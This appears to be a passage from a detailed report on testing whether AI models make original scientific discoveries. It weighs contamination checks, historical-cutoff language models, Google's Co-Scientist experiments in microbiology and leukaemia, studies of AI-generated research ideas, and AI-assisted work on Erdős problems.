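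Together the checks make it unlikely that memorised papers explain the newer models' higher scores, although recitation tests miss much of what a model has seen. The negative correlation adds very little evidence, because with 21 models, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six. A single weak model can shift the correlation, and the oldest model, Mistral 7B, invented reference lists that overlapped with the real ones by as much as 0.17. Copying a target paper would also be a bad strategy, because a grader that finds the paper should mark the copy down as unoriginal.

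DBench-Bio's grader rewards resemblance to a published paper, but graders that look for originality can make the opposite mistake and penalise it. In an early version of AgentIdeaBench, landmark papers rewritten as proposals averaged 4.78, below the 5.20 average for the models' own proposals. The grading models recognised the famous ideas and gave them about 5 for originality, but gave about 8 to fluent recombinations for which they found no precedent.

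Mo and colleagues revised the grading over seven rounds. In the final version, seven award-winning papers averaged 7.71, while the best model's proposals averaged 6.33. The team had used similar papers to adjust the grading, so this result is weaker evidence than a fresh set would have provided. In biology, the landmark papers scored only 0.28 points higher than the strongest model. Mo and colleagues consider originality their least reliable score and think the most important missing check is for specialists to rate the proposals' novelty directly.

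### Early leaks and obvious next steps

Researchers often post a preprint months before a journal publishes their paper, and they may have presented the work at a conference even earlier. A finding published after the cutoff can therefore already be in the training text. *SCIENCEMETER* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could anticipate claims in later papers, and left at least three months between a model's cutoff and the papers treated as new to it. Many journals take longer than that to publish a paper. ResearchBench draws on papers that leading journals published in 2024, some of which were probably circulating in 2023.

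New models also appear faster than test-makers can collect questions. Yang and colleagues intended to use only papers that came out after a model's release, but GPT-5.2 appeared on 11 December 2025 and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Max on 26 January 2026, while the test papers were still coming out. Developers usually stop collecting text some months before a release, so the published papers are unlikely to be in the training data, but preprints of them are a more serious concern.

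Even without a leak, a correct prediction may only repeat what was already known. Wang and colleagues give an example of a future claim: microglia, the brain's immune cells, both harm and protect neurons in Alzheimer's disease. Biologists had been writing about both roles for years, so a model could get this right by repeating the literature. Wang and colleagues counted a prediction as a success only if the model was both right and confident, and their best method reached 37.7%. They note that some predictions they counted as wrong may later prove correct.

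Test-makers could identify the obvious findings by having specialists predict each result before they see the paper. If eight out of ten specialists expect the result, a model that also predicts it has shown only ordinary competence. Correctly predicting a result that nearly all of them miss would be much better evidence, but the model would have to do this for many such results, because a wild guess is occasionally right.

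### Stopping the clock in 1911

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis proposed training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The theory was not an obvious next step from what was known. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asked more loosely whether a system could come up with relativity, and also whether one could invent Go.

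A 1911 cutoff gives the model a lot of help with general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905. In 1907 he realised that a person in free fall does not feel gravity, which became the starting point for the general theory, and in 1911 he calculated that the sun should bend starlight. A complete collection of physics papers up to the end of 1911 would contain both the question and an important part of the answer. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses a harder variant, which stops the training data in 1901 and asks for special relativity.

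The article, from a Chinese business site, predicts that a model would fail the 1901 test even with every physics text of the period. The model might detect the conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's theory of light, but it would try to resolve it while keeping absolute time, because it learned what counts as reasonable from the old texts. Einstein also learned physics from the old texts, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

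Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that models are good at induction, which means finding patterns in data, and are rapidly mastering deduction, which includes formal proof. He thinks they have no mechanism for abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain the facts. His main example is general relativity, because Einstein had so few observations to find a pattern in.

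One experiment suggests that plentiful data does not guarantee that a model will find the law behind it either. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes how Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would arrive at the law of gravity. It produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. But this model specialised in orbits, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about a language model trained on physics books.

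### Models that have read only old books

Several teams have built models for experiments of this kind. The table gives the size of their training text in tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The last column gives the score on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Guessing would score about 25%. The scores come from *A Language Model from 1913* by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who built TypewriterLM.

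| Model | Text ends | Training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 22 billion tokens | 3.3 billion | 36.7% |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 40 billion tokens | 3.3 billion | – |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.2 billion | 43.3% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 2025 | – | 4 billion | 77.4% |

It is hard to keep later knowledge out of the training text. A library may have recorded the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction and footnotes. Luo and colleagues removed ownership stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports that AI systems for transcribing scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. The filter for talkie's training text also let some later material through. That text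 was meant to end in 1930, but the model named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and gave some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Modern material can also leak in when developers train a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used one current Claude model to judge Talkie's replies and another to chat with it, and an earlier version of Talkie came out of this process answering in modern-style lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every word of their example answers, apart from common words such as "the", to appear in a source passage from before 1913.

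To check whether later text had leaked into the training data, Luo and colleagues measured the probability that models assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities varied much less with the date of the event. This is good evidence that the historical models contain little information about later history in general. It doesn't rule out a single page about relativity in the training data, which would be enough to invalidate Hassabis's test.

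### What they made of Einstein's problems

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the most direct attempt at such a test so far. According to 张, Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, in a project called Machina Mirabilis, and tried to get it to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. For general relativity, he supplied the thought experiment about a person in a lift, which grew out of an idea Einstein had in 1907.

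The model mostly failed. It could imitate the language of old physics books but could not explain how the phenomena were related. Its best answer, on the photoelectric effect, was that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses. This was a step toward Einstein's 1905 explanation, that light delivers its energy in separate packets, but the model did not develop the idea. The answer may have come from recombining old ideas, since Newton thought that light consisted of particles and books from before 1900 discuss his view at length.

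Leaks and hints make even this partial success hard to interpret. In his notes on one version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, Hla mentions that the standard model's training text included some material from after 1900. He built this version from a cleaner base. In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he describes training another version to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for the photoelectric effect, the glow of hot bodies and radioactive decay. Physicists in 1900 had many puzzles, and only someone who knew what came later could have picked those three with such confidence. By choosing them, Hla had already done some of the work that Wolf considers hardest.

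The failures are also weak evidence, because a model that gets 36.7% on school science questions would be unlikely to discover relativity even if language models in general could. Some of the questions probably involve things unknown in 1900, but Levine and colleagues found that removing anachronistic questions only halved Talkie's deficit against a twin model trained on modern web pages.

The training text is also poorly suited to the task. Books make up more than 99% of TypewriterLM's text, and scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13%. TypewriterLM and Talkie learned mainly from English, while Einstein published in German. Because of scanning errors, models trained on conventionally scanned text achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human-transcribed text with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

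Levine and colleagues also tested Talkie on Python, a programming language from the 1990s that was absent from its training data. They showed it a few programs and had it write others. With 100 attempts per problem, its only correct programs were one line long or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The result is modest, but hard to explain by a leak into the training data. Scores rose slowly as the models got larger.

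Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, which they estimate is enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If that model failed to find relativity, that would be weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. If it succeeded, someone would have to search the training text for any page that revealed the answer.

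## Hypotheses and research ideas in science outside mathematics

By 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés's group at Imperial College London, together with that of his colleague Tiago Costa, had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. They were keeping the finding secret until they had filed a patent, so no model could have read the answer. Test-makers can seldom get an important finding that is still secret. The two groups used this one to test Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several agents built on the language model Gemini propose, criticise and rank hypotheses.

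### The missing tails

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. Its head holds its DNA, and its tail grips a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, so the tail determines which species the phage can infect. Penadés's group studies stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which lie dormant inside a bacterium until a phage activates them. They then make their own small heads and pack themselves inside, but they have no genes for a complete tail. Yet the group had found the same cf-PICI in seven species of bacteria and could not explain how it had crossed between them.

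*Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the team's answer. The bacterium bursts and releases heads that have no tails. Phages make more tails than they need, so spare tails drift outside the cells, and a head that picks one up can enter whichever species that tail fits. The team tested the idea by mixing heads from one species with tails from phages that infect another.

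According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), Co-Scientist received the research question, the introduction to the team's paper and its list of references, but no results. Two days later it returned five ranked hypotheses. The first was that cf-PICIs widen their range of hosts by interacting with the tails of different phages. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Penadés thought someone had broken into his computer, so he emailed Google to check.

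Penadés gave a more measured account in *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Co-Scientist had supplied only the conclusion and had not mentioned that heads leave the cell without tails. When the team asked it how the combined particles would form, he said, "the reply was crap". It did point to two proteins that join head to tail, which the team already knew to be important. Other AI systems given the same input did not produce the hypothesis.

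Another of the five hypotheses was that cf-PICIs might also spread by conjugation, in which one bacterium passes DNA directly to another. Penadés had never considered this, and his laboratory began to test it. If the experiments confirm it, it will more clearly count as a new result than the hypothesis about tails, which the team had already confirmed.

### What the group had published in 2023

Critics soon pointed to an earlier paper from Penadés's own group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), which had reported that cf-PICIs make their own heads and take only the tails from phages. A commenter in *Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion, objected that the researchers had given Co-Scientist their own related work, so it was filling in gaps between pieces of information it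 had been given.

The objection is largely right that the facts needed for the answer were already available. Anyone who had read the 2023 paper knew that cf-PICIs use phage tails. Every phage biologist knows that the tail determines which species a phage infects, and the question itself included the fact that the same cf-PICI turns up in many species. It takes one more step to conclude that cf-PICIs use many kinds of tail. Penadés says much the same, and finds it frustrating that the answer was in front of him.

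He replies that his group had all these pieces for years and did not put them together. Like everyone else in the field, they assumed that whatever leaves a burst cell is already a complete particle with a head and a tail. If so, a head can take a tail only from a phage in the same cell. Penadés thinks Co-Scientist succeeded because it lacked this bias. A less flattering explanation is that it failed to account for a constraint that happened to be false, and its poor answer about how the particles form suggests that it had not worked out the mechanism. A system that overlooks constraints will sometimes beat the experts, but it will also propose many hypotheses that the experts are right to rule out.

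One success cannot show how often that happens, especially since the researchers had reasons to expect this one. Costa had first asked Co-Scientist about conjugation, and Penadés says he would not have been interested if those answers had been poor. He also calls cf-PICIs "the perfect system to test", because all the pieces were available. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised an AI could make new knowledge by combining existing information. She was more concerned that Google's paper was a showcase that gave few technical details and that other scientists could not easily replicate.

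In 2025, the journal Cell published the team's biological findings and a separate paper on the test, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* by Gottweis, Penades and colleagues. The tail hypothesis counts as recombination on the four grades of novelty, but capable people had wanted this answer for years without finding it.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

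Studies of many ideas give a better picture of what models typically produce. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with language models. These researchers wrote research ideas and rated ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. On average, they rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ideas but slightly less feasible.

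A reader can be wrong about how well an idea will work, so the same three researchers had people carry the ideas out in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). They gave each of 43 researchers one idea at random from a topic that person knew. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 43 researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the data, but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Another 58 specialists then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

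The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but ended up lower on all of them. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, which is the study's firmest result because it compares each idea's later scores with its earlier ones. The final difference between the two groups is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. It is significant on most measures when every review counts separately, but the four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent.

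People working on human ideas spent about 113 hours on average, and those working on AI ideas about 94. This difference could have lowered the AI ideas' scores, although reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same for faithfulness to the original idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a model from 2024, so the scores do not measure how good current models' ideas are.

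The fall in novelty is the strangest figure in the table, because carrying out an idea may show that it doesn't work but can't change whether someone had thought of it before. The central methods stayed the same, yet the AI ideas lost more than a point for novelty and the human ideas lost nothing. At least one of the two ratings must have measured something other than novelty, perhaps how fresh the proposal sounded or how disappointing the results were. An idea's scores before and after it was carried out were also only weakly correlated in most cases. That is a problem for tests such as AgentIdeaBench, which rate only the written proposal.

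### Searching for the source

Reviewers may also call an idea novel because they have not read the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 specialists to treat machine-written research documents with suspicion and look for similar existing work. The specialists judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased earlier work, matching its method point for point, or borrowed significantly from it. These documents did not credit their sources, and they had passed the plagiarism checks built into the systems that wrote them.

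The 24% figure comes from only 50 documents, so its margin of error is about 12 points. The true share could be higher, because specialists can miss an obscure source, or lower, because people who are told to look for copying may be too quick to see it. Human researchers also reinvent old ideas, so a similar search through their proposals would help show how much of the problem is specific to models.

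Even the low end of that range matters for blind ratings. A model has been trained on more papers than any reviewer has read, so it can reproduce an idea the reviewer has never seen, and the reviewer will score it as new. Automated checks are unlikely to solve this. When Gupta and Pruthi had a model deliberately plagiarise ideas, plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching them. Using language models as reviewers also has a weakness. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which model-written reviews focused less on novelty than experts' reviews did.

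### Good answers and good projects

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models on more of the research process than proposing ideas. They also examined whether models that answer research questions well do well on whole projects. Specialists chose projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics and broke them into 43 recurring tasks, such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction. They collected 1,125 questions about these tasks, each with a known answer.

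GPT-5 scored 0.69 out of 1 in biology, 0.60 in chemistry, 0.75 in materials science and 0.60 in physics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions written by specialists, it scored 0.86. Song and colleagues interpret this gap as a difference between examinations and discovery, but the new questions may just be harder. Even specialists need special software to answer some of them, and others come from existing question sets, including GPQA. The subject scores are also averages over tasks with very different results. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on planning how to make a molecule and 0.23 on working out a molecule's structure from its magnetic resonance spectrum.

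The eight projects are more informative. In each, a model proposes a hypothesis, a program scores it, and the model uses the score to make better proposals, repeatedly. One project involved 1.37 million transition metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. The model had to find the one with the highest polarisability, meaning the one whose electrons an electric field shifts most easily. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found it within 100 suggestions. Someone who picked 100 at random would have about one chance in 13,700 of finding it.

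No model had done well on the questions about these complexes, though the scores are rough because there were only 18 such questions. The mismatch is easy to understand. An exam question gives the model one attempt, whereas in the project a bad guess uses up only one calculation and helps the model decide where not to look next. A model can therefore make up for patchy knowledge if it gets quick outside feedback on its guesses. But Song and colleagues already knew the highest value among the 1.37 million, so this was not a new result.

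In planning chemical syntheses, by contrast, the best models scored highly on questions about single steps but struggled to produce a valid route of several steps, and did not beat older specialised programs. GPT-4o did best of the language models on this project, though it was older than the others and did not reason at length before answering. Routes of several steps are hard partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all five steps of a route right only 44% of the time. The models also proposed impossible molecules, and a single one makes a route invalid.

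These are exceptions, since models that did well on a project's questions more often did well on the project too. But no model led on all eight projects, and some did well on a project despite low question scores or poorly despite high ones. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones would probably score higher, but that alone would not make question scores a better predictor of success on projects.

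### Drugs that Co-Scientist suggested

The stronger test is an experiment whose result nobody knows in advance. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports several. The best documented concern acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might work against it, and laboratory staff tested some of them on four leukaemia cell lines and, for comparison, on one cell line without the disease.

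In one round, cancer specialists reviewed the system's 30 highest-ranked suggestions and chose five drugs. Three of them reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, worked at very low concentrations on most of the cell lines. The idea was hardly new, because doctors had already tested the drug in a trial with leukaemia patients, with limited success. Co-Scientist suggested using it on a different group, patients who had not yet been treated.

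In another round, the researchers asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Specialists picked three of the suggestions. Two had little effect, but the third, KIRA6, reduced cell survival. The table shows the amount of KIRA6 needed to produce half of its full effect, so a lower number means more sensitive cells.

| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
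|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Comparison | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive as the comparison cells, which is promising for that type of leukaemia. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 cells were less sensitive than the comparison cells, so a dose strong enough to kill them might harm other cells more. Gottweis and colleagues warn that results in cell cultures may not carry over to patients.

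The significance of these hit rates depends on how many drugs would have worked anyway. Suppose that one drug in ten reduces the survival of such cells. Five drugs chosen at random would then include three or more hits less than 1% of the time, so the first round's result would be unlikely to be luck. Three drugs chosen at random would include at least one hit 27% of the time, so the second round is weak evidence of the system's judgement. The first round is therefore more convincing, but it included a drug that doctors had already tried on leukaemia patients. Specialists also made the final choice in both rounds, so they may deserve some of the credit.

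In a study of liver scarring, Co-Scientist suggested three drugs, and a human expert, Gary Peltz of Stanford University, picked two from his own reading. Google DeepMind reports that in tests on human liver cells, two of the system's drugs reduced scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate, while neither of Peltz's helped. If exactly two of the five drugs work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time. Peltz told PsyPost in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that his prompt specified both the type of biological effect and the experimental method, which narrowed the system's search.

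One of the two successful drugs was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases. Biologists had been studying such drugs as treatments for liver scarring since the 1990s, so the suggestion was a sensible extension of known work. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) makes a similar point about this paper and the one Nature published alongside it, on a system from FutureHouse. It says both groups mostly tested straightforward hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that".

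### Novelty without a proof checker

It is easy to confuse the novelty of a laboratory result like this with the originality of the suggestion that led to it. If nobody had tested KIRA6 on these cells before, the measurements are new, whoever suggested making them. The experiment shows that the suggestion was at least partly right, but checking whether it was original requires a literature search.

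Mathematicians also have to search the literature, and they have sometimes mistaken an old proof that a model had found for a new one. But once Lean has verified a proof, the only remaining doubt is whether somebody had proved the same statement before, and a theorem is precise enough for a specialist to decide whether an older paper contains it. In biology, the question of whether an idea is new often has no yes-or-no answer. Co-Scientist's own assessment of its KIRA6 idea cited earlier research on attacking leukaemia through the protein that KIRA6 blocks, though not with KIRA6, and rated the idea's novelty as moderate. Half of the tail hypothesis was likewise already in the title of a 2023 paper.

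Experiments are also slow, partly because cells take time to grow. Google DeepMind expects the gap between proposing ideas and testing them to widen in most fields, because models are making ideas easier to produce much faster than experiments are becoming easier to run. Gottweis and colleagues analysed a sample of 203 research goals that Co-Scientist had worked on by February 2025, but their laboratory validation covers three areas of biomedicine. Even in computer science, testing the 43 ideas in the study by Si and colleagues took more than 4,000 hours of work.

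Most evaluations therefore rely on opinion. Gottweis and colleagues asked specialists to rank Co-Scientist's proposals against those of three ordinary models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but a random ordering of four systems would give each an average of 2.5. The specialists rated its proposals 3.64 out of 5 for novelty, which meant only that they knew of nothing too similar.

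A search for earlier work can never be complete. Co-Scientist relies on papers that are free to read, so it may miss an earlier publication behind a paywall. It also has little access to failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish. When it suggests a drug that appears in no paper on a disease, the suggestion may be new, or several laboratories may have already tried the drug and dropped it.

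## The Erdős problems: old answers found and new answers made

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, many of which take only a few lines to state. He offered prizes for solutions, from $10 for minor problems to thousands of dollars for those he considered important. People have repeatedly mistaken old answers to these questions for new ones, which complicates using them to test whether a model can produce new results.

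Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began collecting the Erdős problems on a website in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he hoped modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones that mark the limits of mathematical knowledge. By the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

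On Bloom's site, "open" means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it," as Slashdot quotes him, so an open problem may already have been solved. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems went from open to solved, and some of the solutions were already years old.

### Ten solutions that already existed

In autumn 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the open Erdős problems into ChatGPT to see whether it could check the literature, and it found a paper with the answer. Scientific American reports that he then contacted Mark Sellke, who had recently taken leave from a university to work at OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine other problems and partial solutions to 11 more.

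Reports of GPT-5's work on the Erdős problems changed as people repeated them. An early post, quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, announced that GPT-5 had dealt with Problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Sellke then described ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, turned this into "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that they had all been open for decades. The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

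Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he had not known about. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the affair embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post. A few days later Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrongly accused the model of taking answers off the internet and passing them off as its own. GPT-5 had supplied the references, but Weil's post omitted them.

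The search was still useful. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke list published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on another ten, all of which the site had missed. Erdős's questions are scattered over so many sources that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems already solved. Keyword searches often fail because the paper with the answer may use different terms and never mention Erdős. To find it, a reader has to recognise that two differently worded statements are equivalent. This is retrieval, the lowest of the four grades of novelty, but it is demanding work that mathematicians wanted done. Between October and Scientific American's report, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature.

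### A proof on Christmas morning

In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They noticed that the model made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself before any person had.

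A few hours later another user pointed to a 1977 paper that settled the question. Erdős and a colleague named Newman had written it before Erdős posed the problem. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now made it twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

By 4 January he and Price had used the stronger GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which is about when certain numbers divide others. Aristotle, a system made by the startup Harmonic, certified the proof in Lean, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao called it a milestone but noted that the model had received feedback on a first attempt, that the site's users had to work out what Erdős meant by the question, and that similar results with similar proofs already existed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts it among the open but minor problems that were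 solved with known methods. Barreto agrees that the argument closely follows earlier work by the mathematician Carl Pomerance. So the result was new, as far as anyone knows, and the model reached it largely by recombining existing ideas.

### What remained of 700 problems

The user who corrected Barreto at Christmas belonged to a team at Google DeepMind whose AI system had already found the 1977 paper. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that from 2 to 9 December 2025 the team ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and a built-in AI checker picks out the ones that may be correct. Mathematicians then graded the selected proofs.

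| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that the AI checker passed as possibly correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could clearly mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and an answer to the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

More than two thirds of the 200 graded answers were wrong. Another 50 were valid proofs of statements Erdős had not intended, often trivial ones. Some of these mismatches came from copying errors or omissions in the listed problems, but more often Aletheia interpreted a technical term in a legitimate sense that Erdős had not meant. The website copied Erdős's wording of Problem 75 faithfully, but the wording itself was flawed.

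Lean does not remove this difficulty, because it checks only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team announced that an agent had resolved, for a few hundred dollars each, 9 of 353 open Erdős problems that people had already translated into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, and that the agent had unambiguously resolved four of them. For one of the other three, it had settled only a variant.

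Of the 13 meaningful answers in the earlier study, nine were to problems already solved in the literature. Aletheia found the published solution in five cases. In the other four, it produced its own argument, and people later found an older solution. That leaves four new results from 700 attempts, or 0.6%. This is not a success rate for open problems, because some of the 700 already had answers or made no sense as stated, and nobody graded the 488 replies that the checker rejected, some of which may have been correct.

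The four apparently new answers are modest. Two solve only part of a problem, and the answer to Problem 652 follows directly from published results. The specialists thought none of the four was enough for a research paper on its own, and some were at the level of student exercises. They rated the answer to Problem 1051 highest because it did not seem to follow any particular human argument, although it used a classical idea. Mathematicians working with AI later wrote a paper generalising it.

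Checking the proofs took less time than finding out whether they were new and whether they addressed the intended problem. At one stage, the team counted nine solutions as new. That number fell after they searched further, again after they showed the results privately to outside experts, and again after they published. No solution was dropped from the count because of a mathematical error. On this record, a solution that had survived a first search by competent people was still more likely to be old than new. Feng and colleagues describe even the final count as an upper limit.

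### An open problem that was an exam question

Problem 397 went through the whole cycle in a few weeks. It concerns central binomial coefficients, written here as C(n), which count the ways to choose n things out of 2n. For example, C(2) is 6 because there are six ways to choose two things out of four. In 1980 Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether there are only finitely many cases in which two different selections of these numbers have the same product.

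Aletheia found that there are infinitely many. For every whole number k from 3 upwards,

$$C(k)\;C(2k-2)\;C(8k^2-8k+2) = C(k-1)\;C(2k)\;C(8k^2-8k+1)$$

With k = 3 this becomes C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), so dividing both sides by C(49) gives 20 × 70 × 3.96 = 5,544 on the left and 6 × 924 = 5,544 on the right. Each larger k gives another solution. All the difficulty is in finding the recipe, because anyone can verify it with school algebra.

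The Google DeepMind team held back the solution while they checked the rest. Before they announced it, other people obtained the same recipe from GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, and it was taken for a new result. People later found that essentially the same question had been Problem 3 on the first day of China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that a commenter on a mathematics forum had complained it was too easy. Feng and colleagues class their own solution as an independent rediscovery.

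The problem was considered open, but it had been set in an olympiad for teenagers more than a decade earlier and already had a solution. Olympiad problems and their solutions are widely available online, so both models may have seen this one in training. That would explain why they produced the same method, but the problem may also have only one natural solution.

### Remembered or worked out again

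Feng and colleagues use the term "subconscious plagiarism" for the danger that a model may reproduce a proof it absorbed in training without any indication that the proof came from somewhere else. They checked Aletheia's written reasoning to make sure it had not looked up the older solutions, but the reasoning does not show what the model had already learned in training.

They think this very probably happened with Problem 1089, which asks how many points can be placed in a high-dimensional space before they must have a given number of different distances between them. Two mathematicians, both named Bannai, had answered it in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. That paper never appears in Aletheia's reasoning, though its sequel, which has an almost identical title, appears repeatedly.

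For Problem 935 the evidence points the other way. Part of that problem comes down to finding three consecutive numbers whose prime factors are mostly repeated. Aletheia started from the solutions of x² − 8y² = 1, a standard source of pairs of such numbers. For example, x = 17 and y = 6 give 17² = 289 and 8 × 6² = 288. It then showed how to choose a solution so that the next number up is divisible by the square of a large prime. After Feng and colleagues published, Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that he had posted the same construction on the page of a neighbouring problem on 20 November 2025, about two weeks before Aletheia's run. In February 2026 the team reclassified the solution as a rediscovery. But van Doorn posted his comment after the model's training cutoff, and the logs show that Aletheia never opened the page, so it can't have copied him. It could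 still have learned the techniques from textbooks, since specialists know the argument well and might set it for a graduate student.

Both solutions count as rediscoveries, but they provide very different evidence of what the model can do. A search of earlier literature can establish whether a solution is new to mathematics. It cannot establish whether the model reasoned its way to the answer, because that depends on what was in its training data. If Aletheia had no access to van Doorn's solution in any form, its own solution is as strong a sign of ability as it would be if he had never posted his.

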